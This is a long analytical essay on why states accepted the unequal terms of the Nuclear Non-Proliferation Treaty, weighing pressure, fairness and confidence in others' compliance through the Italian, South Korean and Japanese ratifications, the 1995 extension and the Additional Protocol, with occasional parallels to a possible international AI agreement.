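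These results suggest that protection was a better inducement than money, but they don't fit the model neatly. The effect of guarantees became clear only after Verdier separated out the Rio Pact, a defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries. Its members ratified 57 per cent more slowly than other states, which he cannot readily explain. NATO's guarantee also dates from 1949, so it cannot have been offered in return for signing a treaty in 1968, although the wish to keep it may still have influenced allies. More importantly, Verdier deliberately left the unkept promise of disarmament out of his analysis, so his figures show that interests mattered but not that they mattered more than fairness.

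Pressure also varied over time. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which was meant to disadvantage states that stayed out, did not meet for thirteen years from the late 1970s. France and West Germany were willing to sell plants that the United States, Canada and Australia wanted to restrict. Between 1977 and 1991, states ratified at about half the rate of the years before and after. Verdier attributes this to the exporters' disunity, but the Cold War, which covered most of the period, is another possible reason.

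### Why the superpowers worked together

A state had less to fear from its own superpower's threats if it could turn to the other superpower for help. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that widespread non-proliferation was possible only because the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to coerce some states into complying. Collusion let them share the burden of enforcement and kept either from exploiting the other's restraint. They had reason to cooperate because early proliferation had disrupted relations within their alliances. Coe and Vaynman found support in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or comply with it.

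But in Coe and Vaynman's theory, even two superpowers lack the resources to coerce everybody, so they can enforce an agreement only if most states comply voluntarily under a "grand bargain". The terms therefore have to satisfy most members, so that only a few need to be threatened. This leaves more room for fairness to matter than a theory based on pressure alone would.

Historians have questioned how far the collusion went and what caused it. Leopoldo Nuti, a historian of Italian nuclear policy, gives more weight to Soviet concern about West Germany and to the superpowers' growing nuclear parity, as Maddux (2017) reports in *Article Review Forum 68*. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue in *A subtle call to greatness* that the Cold War gave states outside the treaty opportunities to evade superpower pressure, and that American non-proliferation policy became much stronger after the Soviet Union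 collapsed. This fits Verdier's data, in which the rate of ratification more than doubled after 1990.

### Italy, South Korea and Japan after India's test

The best evidence of how pressure worked comes from Italy, South Korea and Japan, which had signed the NPT but were slow to ratify it. India, which had refused to join, exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called it peaceful. O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, used diplomatic records to trace how the test affected ratification in the three countries. In Italy and Japan it at first made ratification less likely, because opponents could argue that the treaty was failing and that their own country should keep its options open.

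The test also changed American and Canadian policy. In 1969 President Nixon had told his officials that there would be "no arm twisting of other states". Five days after the explosion, Henry Kissinger ordered a review, and by August officials were urging him to press Italy and Japan, which they thought were close to a decision. Canada had a more direct reason to act, since it had supplied the reactor that produced India's plutonium, and it decided to make no nuclear deals with states that had not ratified the NPT.

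| State | Supplier | What it threatened to withhold | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Canada | A power reactor and a research reactor | 23 April 1975 |
| Italy | Canada; United States | Canadian uranium; American fuel, technology and export credits | 2 May 1975 |
| Japan | United States | Nuclear fuel, technology and equipment | 8 June 1976 |

After the oil crisis of 1973, Italy wanted more nuclear power and asked Washington to help finance four plants. In January 1975 Fred Iklé, the head of the American arms control agency, warned an Italian diplomat that relations over credits and nuclear cooperation could deteriorate unless Italy ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Canada was blunter when Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau visited Rome in March, promising only that it would consider Italy's request for uranium once Italy had ratified.

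Italy tried to get the inspections its uranium suppliers required without ratifying the NPT. A safeguards agreement with the IAEA covered seven European countries but would apply only while they were parties to the treaty. Italian officials asked for a waiver of that condition, but the Americans and Europeans refused. Prime Minister Aldo Moro later explained that the countries supplying Italy's uranium had "unmistakably conditioned" their deliveries on ratification.

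O'Mahoney shows that South Korea decided to ratify before the US Senate acted, although many scholars credit the United States with the ratification. On 19 December 1974 Canada's cabinet made ratification a condition of selling South Korea a reactor, and its foreign minister put this in writing on 6 January. In late January an American official told a Canadian diplomat that Washington had not made ratification a condition of any of its dealings with Seoul. On 26 February a Canadian diplomat learned in confidence that President Park Chung Hee had decided to ratify. The Senate resolution, which sought to hold up a loan for a Korean nuclear plant, came in March 1975, and South Korea ratified in April.

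These dates count against Sukin's suggestion that American threats to withdraw military support were probably instrumental. The United States may still have had some influence, because one historian O'Mahoney cites thinks that officials in Seoul took the Canadian letter to reflect American concerns. South Korea's weapons programme also continued after ratification, until December 1976. This is the danger in Verdier's model, where a state that joins under pressure may still want to cheat.

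Japan's case suggests that Washington did not consistently promote the treaty. In January 1972 Nixon told Prime Minister Eisaku Sato that Japan "might take its time" over ratification and so keep potential enemies guessing. Kissinger privately repeated the advice later that year and in 1973. Japanese opponents of the treaty then argued that the United States did not want Japan to join. After India's nuclear test, Kissinger and President Ford had to persuade Japan that American policy had changed.

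American officials also had to make membership seem worthwhile. The United States had just offered reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified the treaty, and this suggested that countries could get nuclear technology without joining. Members of Congress criticised the deals, and the administration attached stricter inspections to them. By September 1975 Kissinger was telling Japan that ratification would make American nuclear exports simpler. Two months later the Nuclear Suppliers Group met for the first time, and Japanese industrialists concluded that their future supplies depended on the treaty. Japan did follow American signals, as Gibbons's theory predicts, but for several years those signals discouraged ratification.

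### Canada as a middle power

Canada made the most explicit threats in two of the three cases. Most theories of superpower pressure leave Canada out because it had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear monopoly to defend. O'Mahoney suggests that the United States found it harder to be coercive because it had more alliance interests at stake in each relationship. Canada also had reactors and uranium that the other states wanted.

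Gibbons argues that only a superpower could build and maintain a regime of this size. The Canadian cases are consistent with that, since Canada influenced two countries that wanted to buy what it sold. But they show that middle powers may enforce an unequal agreement as well as submit to it. In AI, the Netherlands could have similar leverage through its chipmaking machines, and South Korea through its memory chips, if their governments chose to use it.

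These cases also show a weakness in statistical studies of pressure. One study that O'Mahoney discusses found that, on average, NPT members were no more likely than other states to receive civil nuclear help. But Canada and the United States never had to carry out their threats against Italy, South Korea and Japan, because all three ratified. Data on who received help don't capture threats that worked without being carried out, so they can make pressure look weaker than it was.

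### Rivalry with a major power

Unequal terms can deter a state from joining an agreement even if nobody thinks them unjust. The political scientist Tobias Risse made this argument in a 2025 article, which the Peace Research Center Prague summarises in *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control*. An arms control agreement usually restrains both a state and its rival, so rivalry increases both what the state gives up and what it gains. But major powers can shape agreements to avoid restrictions on themselves. A weaker rival then gives up weapons while the major power accepts little restraint in return.

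*External Threats, Internal Threats, and State Support for Arms Control* (Risse 2022), an earlier version of the study, measured support through votes in the UN General Assembly. Risse and an assistant coded 1,178 resolutions from the 1994/95 to 2016/17 sessions by whether they strengthened or weakened arms control. A vote that favoured arms control counted as 1, a neutral vote as 0.5 and a vote that opposed it as 0. The analysis of major-power rivalry used 159,423 votes by 169 states.

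Among states that were not major powers, having a major power as a rival lowered support by 0.010. This is equivalent to moving one step down the scale, for example from favourable to neutral, on about two resolutions in a hundred. The effect among major powers was not statistically significant. Major powers with weaker rivals were more supportive, as one might expect if agreements tend to restrain the weaker side. Risse (2024), a companion article, examined rivalry in general and estimated an effect close to zero.

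The effect is small, although most states vote for most of these resolutions and so have little room to differ. UN resolutions are also not binding, and voting for one demands much less of a state than ratifying a treaty. The explanation also has difficulty accounting for the United States, which is better placed than any other state to shape agreements in its favour but had the lowest average support. Either the resolutions differ from the treaties that major powers negotiate, or those powers have less influence over arms control than Risse assumes.

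His categories also fit this subject imperfectly. He counts Germany, Japan, France and the United Kingdom as major powers, along with the United States, China and Russia, so the finding does not cover four of the most important middle powers in AI. It also has little bearing on Canada or the Netherlands, which have no comparable military rivalry. It is more relevant to India, which has a long-running dispute with China and might reasonably ask whether an AI agreement would restrain China as much as India.

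### Cost and grievance

An unequal obligation can leave a state worse off than equal terms would, for instance by making it weaker against a rival or its power industry less competitive. It can also cause a grievance, meaning that the state objects to being treated worse than others without good reason, whether or not it loses anything by it.

Objections to losses and objections to unfair treatment call for different remedies. A government that minds only its losses should accept unequal terms if someone compensates it. Verdier's condition for joining does not include what other countries receive, so a better offer to a neighbour makes no difference. A government that feels unfairly treated may refuse compensation and ask for the neighbour's terms. South Korea's complaint about Japan's freedom to enrich uranium may have combined both objections.

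Even under heavy pressure, governments talked about equality. The Italian diplomat whom Iklé warned in January 1975 complained that everyone was putting Italy's feet to the fire, although neither superpower had "cried out" after India's explosion. Italy still ratified less than four months later. Japan both complained and bargained. Sato told Nixon in 1972 that only inspections were holding up ratification, and Japan wanted terms no worse than those of Euratom, the European nuclear authority, which carried out many of its own inspections.

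Threats and rewards alone do not easily explain why Japan spent years comparing its inspection terms with West Germany's. One possible reason is commercial, since stricter inspections would have put Japanese firms at a disadvantage against West German ones, but Japan could have addressed that by asking for lighter inspections or for money. Equal terms may also have been easier to defend in parliament, where a minister could say that Japan had done as well as West Germany.

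Japan also accepted that the United States would keep nuclear weapons and Japan would not have them, but it bargained over its position relative to other non-nuclear industrial states. This suggests that equality with its peers was part of what Japan wanted in return for joining. Giving Japan terms like Euratom's was a much smaller commitment for Washington than a defence guarantee.

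## The view that confidence in others' compliance decides who joins

India's 1974 nuclear test gave opponents of the NPT in Italy and Japan a new argument, because it suggested that a state could give up nuclear weapons and then watch others acquire them. The test had not made the treaty's terms less fair, and nobody had withdrawn an offer of uranium or military protection. A government worried that others will acquire what it gives up might reject an agreement that it considers both fair and profitable.

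The political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow thinks confidence in others' compliance best explains who joined the NPT. In *Membership* (2022), a chapter of *Signing Away the Bomb*, he argues that states hesitate to forgo nuclear weapons unless they expect others to do the same. They judge this by how many states have already joined, how strong the verification is, how effective enforcement has been, and whether members have a history of cooperation. If Kaplow is right, a middle power may accept unequal obligations when it trusts the other parties to comply, and refuse even equal ones when it doesn't.

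### How much compliance a state needs

Kaplow argued in a 2014 conference paper, *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, that each member of a treaty complies if it expects enough compliance from the others to make its own worthwhile, and cheats if it expects less. *Membership* applies similar reasoning to the decision to join.

An invented example shows how such a minimum could arise. Suppose a state loses 4 points by building nuclear weapons, loses 10 if only its rival has them, and gains 1 if only it has them. If the rival holds back, the state does better by holding back too (0 rather than −3), but if the rival arms, the state does better by arming (−4 rather than −10). It should hold back only if it puts the chance of the rival's restraint above two-thirds.

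In Verdier's model, by contrast, a state's confidence that its rival will comply does not affect whether it joins, because a state that arms alone gains exactly as much as its unarmed rival loses. The two theories rest on different assumptions about why states want nuclear weapons. Confidence matters more if states mainly fear being the only one without them than if they also hope to dominate an unarmed rival.

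One of Kaplow's examples in the 2014 paper, the prisoner's dilemma, makes this point less clear. In this game, each of two players does better when the other cooperates. But in a single round each does best by cheating whatever the other does, so confidence that the other will cooperate is not enough to produce cooperation. Kaplow also mentions repeated games, which fit the argument better because a cheat can expect retaliation in later rounds.

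Kaplow does not expect the argument to hold for every treaty. A government that mistreats its own citizens gives its neighbours no direct reason to mistreat theirs, so human rights agreements depend much less on confidence in others' compliance. Kaplow also acknowledges that one state's behaviour may matter more than another's. In a trade agreement, a government might care about the complying states' share of world exports rather than their number. Similarly, if a middle power suspected the United States or China of breaking an AI agreement, the compliance of a hundred states without frontier developers would do little to reassure it.

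### How governments judge one another

Governments can read a treaty's inspection rules before anyone has had time to cheat, so these rules are their earliest evidence of whether others will comply. In Kaplow's account, a state that expects inspectors to catch it has less reason to cheat, and the other members, knowing this, have less reason to worry. Members need more verification when violations are harder to see. Companies that lose sales to an illegal tariff will complain without any inspectorate, but weapons programmes are much easier to hide, so weak inspection makes governments pessimistic about compliance. In 1999, for example, opponents of the test ban in the US Senate argued that technical barriers would prevent adequate verification.

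Members also gain or lose confidence after a treaty takes effect, depending on whether they discover fewer or more violations than they expected. If they discover more, some may no longer be confident enough to comply and may begin to cheat, which adds to the violations the other members see. Better information can therefore weaken a treaty as well as strengthen it.

A clean record may also mean only that inspectors have missed violations. Before 1991 the NPT's record looked better than it was, because Iraq had been doing some of its secret nuclear work next to buildings that IAEA inspectors were visiting.

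Enforcement is probably the least certain of Kaplow's four signals. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* points out that neither the NPT nor the IAEA can enforce compliance, and argues that they contribute by detecting violations. Punishment depends on other states. Kaplow (2015) observes that most security institutions have no formal means of punishing members, but that states routinely press cheats to comply, partly to protect the institution's reputation. This makes assurance hard to separate from American power, because a government may trust its neighbours to comply only because it expects Washington to punish them if they don't.

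### Who joined the NPT, and when

Kaplow uses archival documents to examine how Australia and Switzerland decided to ratify. Australia, a US ally, signed the treaty in February 1970 and ratified it in January 1973. Switzerland, which was neutral and had no ally to protect it, signed in November 1969 and ratified in March 1977. Australia's delay fits poorly with the theory that close US partners need little persuading.

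But the dates have other possible explanations. Australia ratified within weeks of a new Labor government taking office, so the change of government may explain the timing better than anything that had happened to the treaty. Switzerland ratified after its neighbours Italy and West Germany did in 1975, which fits Kaplow's argument. But by then the main nuclear exporters had also begun to coordinate their rules, which gave a country with nuclear power stations a commercial reason to join.

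Kaplow also tested the theory on data about which states belonged to the NPT, and concluded that changes in the treaty's perceived effectiveness explain joining better than American pressure does. One of the four signals, the number of existing members, is hard to interpret in such a test. A large membership may reassure a government, but it also makes the states still outside more isolated, easier to pressure and more likely to look disreputable. Any of these effects could produce a correlation between the number of members and later decisions to join.

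The evidence on compliance is clearer. A 2022 article summarised on Kaplow's *Research* page analysed nuclear weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010 and found that members of the nuclear non-proliferation regime were more likely to pursue weapons when there had been more violations in the preceding years. This would be expected if cheating by some members destroyed the confidence of others.

Still, few members have ever cheated. Even at the peak, only six were seeking nuclear weapons, so the finding depends on the decisions of a handful of governments. Some of those decisions shared causes. Iran and Iraq were enemies, and one Pakistani smuggling network sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The finding also concerns states that had already joined, and a state could join for money and later cheat out of fear.

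Kaplow objects that the pressure theory does not easily explain why patterns of membership changed over time. The United States was powerful throughout the treaty's history, but states joined at very different rates.

Gibbons plausibly answers that American effort varied even when American power did not. *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* contrasts a steady non-proliferation bureaucracy with presidents whose commitment rose and fell. In a roundtable on the book (Craig, Amadae and colleagues 2024, *Roundtable Review 15-35*), the political scientist Nicholas Miller asked whether signatures and ratifications had slowed under Nixon and then sped up under Ford or Carter. Gibbons replied that Japan might have joined sooner if Nixon and Kissinger had shown more interest, and that other governments were watching Japan. Gibbons also thought it at least plausible that a strong request from Nixon would have persuaded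 Indonesia to ratify before 1979.

Verdier's figures show that states ratified most slowly between 1977 and 1991, which is a problem for this answer because Gibbons told Miller that Carter and Reagan had both worked to make membership universal. Kaplow's theory fits these years better. The 1980 review conference ended without agreement, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 although it was under IAEA safeguards, and American intelligence agencies concluded in 1982 that the regime was in trouble. But the most willing states had already joined by then, which would have slowed ratification under either theory.

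The early 1990s are harder for Kaplow to explain. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how far Iraq, a party to the NPT, had advanced towards a bomb. Many analysts feared that this had ruined the credibility of safeguards. Yet many more states joined, including South Africa in 1991 and France and China in 1992. One could reply that the UN punished Iraq severely, or that South Africa had given up its weapons and so helped to persuade other African states. But the theory relies on four signals that can conflict, and unless its supporters decide beforehand how to weigh them, they can explain almost any outcome.

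A single event can also have opposite effects on different governments. In 2015 Kaplow and Gibbons expected a nuclear deal with Iran to reassure some states that the nonproliferation regime was effective, and to tempt others to expand their own nuclear industries as a precaution.

### Strict rules and wide membership

Many scholars of international organisations believe that negotiators must choose between "depth" and "breadth". A deep agreement requires its members to change their behaviour substantially and includes checks that they have done so. On this view, each added demand keeps some state out, so strict agreements remain small, and an agreement that nearly everyone joins probably requires very little. A negotiator who wanted many countries in an AI agreement would therefore ask for a yearly report rather than inspections of data centres.

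Kaplow argues that strong verification and effective enforcement give a hesitant state a reason to join rather than to stay out, because they make it more likely that others will comply. Each new member then makes the treaty look more effective to the next state considering it. A negotiator who weakened the inspections to attract more members could therefore end up with fewer.

This argument supports strict inspection much better than it supports strict limits on what states may do. A treaty that banned civilian uranium enrichment as well as nuclear weapons would have been stricter than the NPT, but it would hardly have been more attractive to Brazil, however well inspectors enforced it. Similarly, an AI agreement that combined modest limits with strict inspection might attract states that would reject stricter limits.

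Inspections in other countries reassure a state, but inspections on its own territory burden it. Japan's long effort to obtain terms like Euratom's was partly an attempt to limit that burden.

However, inspection can benefit a state that others suspect. Gibbons told Craig and colleagues that when Cuba joined the NPT, it waived an arrangement that would have let it avoid inspectors. A former IAEA official explained that Cuba wanted to be as transparent as possible. After Bolton's accusation about biological weapons, Cuba had good reason to show inspectors it was hiding nothing.

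The NPT's unequal safeguards make Kaplow's argument harder to apply. IAEA inspectors can give Egypt some confidence that Iran is not diverting uranium, but they cannot tell Egypt whether the United States or Russia is honouring the promise to pursue disarmament. Stricter safeguards therefore increase confidence only in the non-proliferation half of the bargain.

### Fairness, interest and assurance in one model

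The three views are easier to compare as parts of a single decision. The model below is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities. A state joins an agreement if

Bq + T − C − G > R.

B is the benefit a state would get from the other parties' restraint, and q is the chance that they comply. T stands for inducements. C is the cost of the state's own restraint, including the cost of inspections, and G is the weight it gives any grievance about unfair terms. R is the value of staying out, which a threat of punishment would reduce.

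Suppose that B is 10, q is 0.5, T is 1, C is 4, G is 2.5 and R is 0. The left side is 5 + 1 − 4 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the state stays out. Removing the grievance raises the total to 2, and the state joins. It also joins if q rises to 0.6 or if another country adds 1 to the inducements, since either change raises the total to 0.5. A state with a real grievance may therefore join even if the terms become no fairer.

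The model may also explain why people disagree about depth and breadth. For this state, inspections that raise q from 0.5 to 0.6 are worth 1. It joins if the inspections impose a burden of 0.4 but still stays out if the burden is 0.6. A state with a B of only 2 would gain 0.2 from the same inspections, so it would object to either burden. Stricter inspection could thus attract states that have much to fear from others' cheating and repel those that have little, and both sides of the argument could be right about different countries.

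R is more troublesome than the example suggests, because a state may benefit from an agreement without joining it. If the United States and China slowed a dangerous kind of AI development, Brazil would be safer whether or not it signed. If outsiders get half the benefit of the parties' restraint and q is 0.6, staying out is worth 3 and joining is worth 0.5. If outsiders got the whole benefit, greater confidence would not affect the decision. Assurance gives a state a reason to join only if its membership brings something extra, for example because others will not restrain themselves unless it joins or because only members see the inspection reports.

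The quantities are also less independent than the formula suggests. For example, a failure by the nuclear powers to disarm lowers q and raises G. The model also lacks separate terms for some factors that scholars think important. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* (Herzog 2025) sorts scholars' explanations into five camps: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that depend on the treaty, and domestic politics. In the model, domestic politics can matter only by changing how a government weighs the quantities, as may have happened in Australia after the election of December 1972.

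### Evidence that could reveal a state's motives

In the example, three different changes each led the same state to join. Somebody who saw only the ratification could not tell which change had happened. The NPT's membership of 191 is therefore poor evidence either that its members find it fair or that the United States pushed them into it. Herzog thinks researchers have not yet settled which explanation is right and emphasises that several causes may operate at once.

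A government's own explanation may not help much because, as Gibbons notes about Cuba, states almost never admit that they gave in to pressure, least of all from an old adversary. Gibbons also accepted Miller's point that many private requests to friendly governments had a coercive effect, so the absence of public threats proves little. Archives are more revealing, but another member of the roundtable, the political scientist Michal Onderco, observed that Gibbons's documents are mostly American and often lack the perspective of the countries that Washington was trying to persuade. Such documents may well make American diplomacy look more decisive than it was.

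Evidence about what states asked for, and how they reacted when circumstances changed, would separate the three views better.

| Observation | If fairness matters most | If interest and pressure matter most | If assurance matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed shortly before the state joined | The terms became more equal, or it gained a say in them | Another state made an offer or a threat | Verification improved, or an important rival accepted the same limits |
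| What it asked for in negotiations | The same terms as comparable states, even without material gain | Money, technology, protection or exemptions | Closer inspection of others |
| How it responds to payment for accepting unequal terms | It still refuses, or joins and resists further duties | It joins if the payment is large enough | It remains reluctant while it doubts the others |
| How it reacts when another member cheats | It objects mainly if the cheat gets special treatment | It changes little unless its own security or the penalties change | It reconsiders its own restraint |
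| What it does when rewards or threats end | It stays if it accepts the terms as fair | It cheats or leaves if restraint no longer pays | It stays while others comply |

By these tests, the evidence for pressure is strongest in South Korea and Italy, which ratified within months of Canada setting explicit conditions. Japan's case is less clear, because its insistence on matching West Germany's inspection terms is consistent with both a concern for fairness and commercial interest.

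The strongest evidence that fairness matters would be that states cooperated more when the nuclear powers kept their side of the bargain. Gibbons found little sign that promises to disarm had increased adherence to the regime, but a state that had heard such promises before might reasonably wait for actual disarmament. Gibbons also thinks the past may be a poor guide, because frustration has grown and the United States will probably be less able to overcome it.

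The most informative events change one part of a government's decision and leave the rest nearly unchanged. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 exception for India made the treatment of NPT members look less fair without revealing that any of them had cheated. If members became less cooperative afterwards, resentment is a more likely cause than doubt about others' compliance. The discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme, by contrast, exposed cheating while the treaty's terms stayed the same. The IAEA responded by writing the Additional Protocol, which is optional, so governments' decisions about it are better evidence of what they would tolerate than their NPT membership is.

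## What states accepted and refused under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments began arguing about unequal inspection while the superpowers were still drafting the NPT, thirty years before the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. Some of the strongest objections came from American allies with nuclear industries to protect.

### The offers of 1967

West Germany had already promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, so the draft treaty's one-sided inspections were a newer worry than its ban. German firms were beginning to compete with American ones for reactor sales. Inspectors might interrupt production or learn trade secrets, risks that General Electric and Westinghouse would not face. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, called the treaty a new Versailles "of cosmic dimensions".

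Japan also worried that the treaty would hurt its firms. Italy, like West Germany, wanted Euratom's inspectors to keep their role. France also belonged to Euratom, but as a nuclear-weapon state it would not have to accept IAEA inspection, so the treaty could divide countries that shared a market in nuclear goods.

On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear plants to the IAEA, except those with direct significance for national security. He said he was not asking any country to accept safeguards that the United States would refuse. Britain made a similar offer two days later, and the other three nuclear-weapon states had made voluntary agreements by the end of the 1980s.

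The offers were a concession that civilian plants should bear similar burdens whoever owned them. They did not change the inequality in weapons, and they were a smaller concession than Johnson's words suggested. The United States decided which of its plants to exclude, and its agreement took effect only in 1980. Hibbs writes in *The IAEA Additional Protocol after the 2010 NPT Review* that the IAEA has inspected plants in the five states only when it gained something else from the visit, such as experience with a new type of facility.

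The allies accepted an offer that left open how many American plants the inspectors would visit. A government that cared only about its firms' costs would have wanted to know that number, so the principle was probably worth something to them. They also obtained practical protection from the standard safeguards agreement, which the IAEA's board approved in 1971. It concentrated routine inspection on agreed "strategic points" in each plant and required the agency to protect commercial secrets.

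For the next twenty years, inspectors mostly checked material that states had declared. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, explains in NTI's *Is the Additional Protocol ‘Optional’?* (2011) that the IAEA already had the right to look for undeclared material but hadn't developed the procedures or technology to do it. Iraq disproved experts' assumption that a secret programme would be detected through material missing from declared plants. The limits that made inspections tolerable to industrial states arguably also made them less reassuring to everyone else.

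### The permanent extension of 1995

When the NPT's first 25 years ended, its members could extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. For states that resented the two classes of membership, this was their best chance to demand disarmament in return for their consent. Indonesia proposed renewable periods of 25 years and warned that a permanent extension would "ratify inequality in international relations". Venezuela wanted only five years. Mexico and Egypt also opposed the American demand for an indefinite extension without conditions.

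*The Politics of NPT Extension* (2023), an assessment written before the conference and later put online by an archive, describes a consensus for the American position as unlikely. According to the assessment, sustained high-level lobbying could win a simple majority, which was all the treaty required. A two-thirds majority was possible if the nuclear powers made significant progress on arms control, their side of the bargain.

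The conference extended the treaty indefinitely on 11 May 1995 without a vote. It also adopted three texts. The first strengthened the five-yearly reviews. The second set out principles and objectives, including a test ban and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons. The third called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

In *Can justice and fairness ever matter in arms control?* (2001), Albin concluded that the negotiating parties had to address equity to reach these decisions. As Tannenwald summarises the argument, Egypt, Jordan, Syria, Kuwait and Lebanon would not agree to a permanent treaty while Israel stayed outside it with unsafeguarded nuclear facilities. Without the Middle East resolution, the Arab states would have forced a vote.

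In *The Hard-Fought Battle for NPT Extension*, Gibbons (2022) attributes the result to the United States, which used its whole range of tools, from routine diplomacy to coercion. She points out that the non-nuclear states received no legally binding commitments in return. S. M. Amadae sets out her account in the roundtable by Craig and colleagues: the United States split the non-aligned states by persuading South Africa not to support Indonesia's demands on the test ban, disarmament and security guarantees.

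The United States lobbied thoroughly for the extension. It needed a majority of all parties, so an absent state in effect voted against it, and only 84 of 140 had attended the 1990 review. American officials proposed moving the conference from Geneva to New York, where more small states have missions, and 174 states took part. The US Department of Energy paid for a representative of Palau to fly in. President Clinton sent firm messages to Egypt and to Mexico, whose economy Washington had helped to rescue a few months earlier. The American envoy Thomas Graham toured the world's capitals, partly because, as Shaw notes, UN ambassadors normally had wide discretion and he wanted their governments to bind them to a position.

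The two accounts explain different parts of the result. Lobbying probably secured the majority, and once the opponents knew they would lose a vote, they had little to gain by insisting on one. But Washington also wanted to avoid a vote, since a treaty that a large minority had opposed making permanent would have looked weak. The Arab states could therefore ask for something in return for not forcing a vote, and they got the Middle East resolution. Demands for fairness thus affected the terms of the extension more than whether it happened.

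In Albin's example, Egypt and Syria demanded that Israel accept the same limits. They had fought several wars with Israel, so their demand can also be read as a request for security or assurance as much as for equal treatment. Doubts about other states affected the supporters too. Italy had opposed a permanent treaty in the 1960s but backed one in 1995, explaining that the main danger had shifted from the nuclear arms race to the spread of weapons to more countries and possibly to terrorists.

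South Africa's motives are especially hard to separate. The country had recently given up its own nuclear weapons and wanted the treaty to last, but it also needed American investment. One member of its delegation asked how a country could avoid looking as if it had caved in when its own concerns led it to the position Washington wanted.

Gibbons's account also has exceptions. Tom Sauer, another member of the roundtable, counts Indonesia and Egypt in 1995 as American failures because Washington never persuaded either country. Both let the decision pass without supporting it. Onderco adds that the United States would have struggled to win over many countries without the European Union's help.

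The same conference also showed that states can accept a treaty while holding grievances about it. Many governments had wanted to link the extension to a review of how well members had kept their promises, but ACRONYM's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) found that the two were discussed largely separately. The parties made the treaty permanent but could not agree on whether the nuclear powers were honouring it, and the review ended without an agreed declaration. Albin considered the dispute over disarmament the most important reason there was no declaration.

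The promises made in 1995 have fared badly. The test ban is not in force, negotiations on a treaty to stop producing nuclear material for weapons have not begun, and the Middle East has no zone free of nuclear weapons. In *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, du Preez (2026) judged the parties to be at least as divided as they were in 1995. Yet no state has given notice of withdrawal because of these failures.

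### Who accepted the Additional Protocol

States can refuse the Additional Protocol without leaving the NPT, which makes the protocol the closest thing to an experiment in the treaty's history. A state that accepts it must declare much more than its nuclear material, including research on the nuclear fuel cycle and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors may also visit undeclared places. NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) also lists practical duties, such as giving inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year.

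The five nuclear-weapon states accepted far less. In 1998 the United States agreed to a protocol as a gesture to the many non-nuclear states that had criticised the idea during negotiations. Johnson had made a similar gesture in 1967. Hibbs describes the US protocol's national security exclusion and detailed limits on access. The Bush administration told the IAEA that inspections in the United States were meant to help improve safeguards elsewhere, not to account for American material. The protocols of China, Britain, France and Russia also restrict access.

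Most states with something to inspect signed the Protocol within its first fourteen years, which suggests that resentment of unequal terms does not usually decide what states do. Carlson's 2011 article counted 55 signatures among 62 states with "significant nuclear activities", but only 47 of those protocols were in force. In August 2026, Carlson (2026) reported in *Nuclear Safeguards Must Be Strengthened, Not Compromised* that 55 of the 65 non-nuclear-weapon states with nuclear facilities had accepted the Protocol, along with more than three-quarters of all NPT parties. The two categories differ slightly, so the figures cannot show exactly how many states have joined since 2011.

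Governments were less willing as a group. At the 2010 review conference, several states wanted to make the Protocol compulsory, or at least to call it the treaty's standard for safeguards. The Non-Aligned Movement objected, and the final document described joining as a "sovereign decision". But NTI reports that 135 states had signed by March 2011, and these must have included many of the movement's roughly 120 members. Those governments accepted the inspections but refused to make them compulsory. We would expect this refusal from Tannenwald's argument about new obligations, but it had a limited effect on how much inspection took place.

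A better test is to compare states that share the grievance but have different amounts to lose. The six countries behind Ireland's 2026 statement, known as the New Agenda Coalition, have criticised the nuclear powers for decades. Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa have all accepted the Protocol, while Brazil and Egypt have long refused it. Indonesia, which had condemned the permanent extension as unequal, brought the Protocol into force in 1999. The complaint about disarmament therefore predicts poorly which states refuse, and something more particular to Brazil and Egypt must explain their decisions.

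Evidence from small states supports the same conclusion. A country with no reactors loses little by refusing on principle, since no supplier is waiting to sell it nuclear technology. Yet Hibbs records that the number of protocols in force rose from 94 in December 2009 to 115 in February 2012, mostly through states without significant nuclear activities, such as Chad, which brought the hundredth into force. States that had not joined often lacked officials and money. But Hibbs expects developing countries to be more receptive if the nuclear powers address their concerns about disarmament and access to technology, so fairness may still affect how quickly they act.

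### Brazil, Egypt and Saudi Arabia

Brazil's stated reason is fairness. Its defence policy rejects further non-proliferation commitments until the nuclear-weapon states make progress on disarmament. But Hibbs traces the opposition mainly to the defence ministry and the armed forces, which are developing nuclear-powered submarines and fear that wider inspection would interfere. Some officers privately favoured keeping the option of a nuclear weapon, although the foreign ministry denied any such ambition. Brazil may also have worried about an awkward negotiation over old nuclear waste.

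Brazil also had a substitute to offer for the Protocol. It and Argentina inspect each other's plants through a joint agency, ABACC, which also works with the IAEA. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group revised its rules on enrichment technology in 2011, many members wanted to require the Protocol. Brazil belongs to the group, which decides by consensus. The final text allowed a regional arrangement like ABACC instead, so Brazil lost little by refusing the Protocol.

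Argentina and Brazil have the same official position on the Protocol, but for different reasons. Argentina rarely speaks against it and might accept it, in Hibbs's judgement, but will not do so without Brazil. Its refusal has more to do with its relations with Brazil than with the five nuclear powers.

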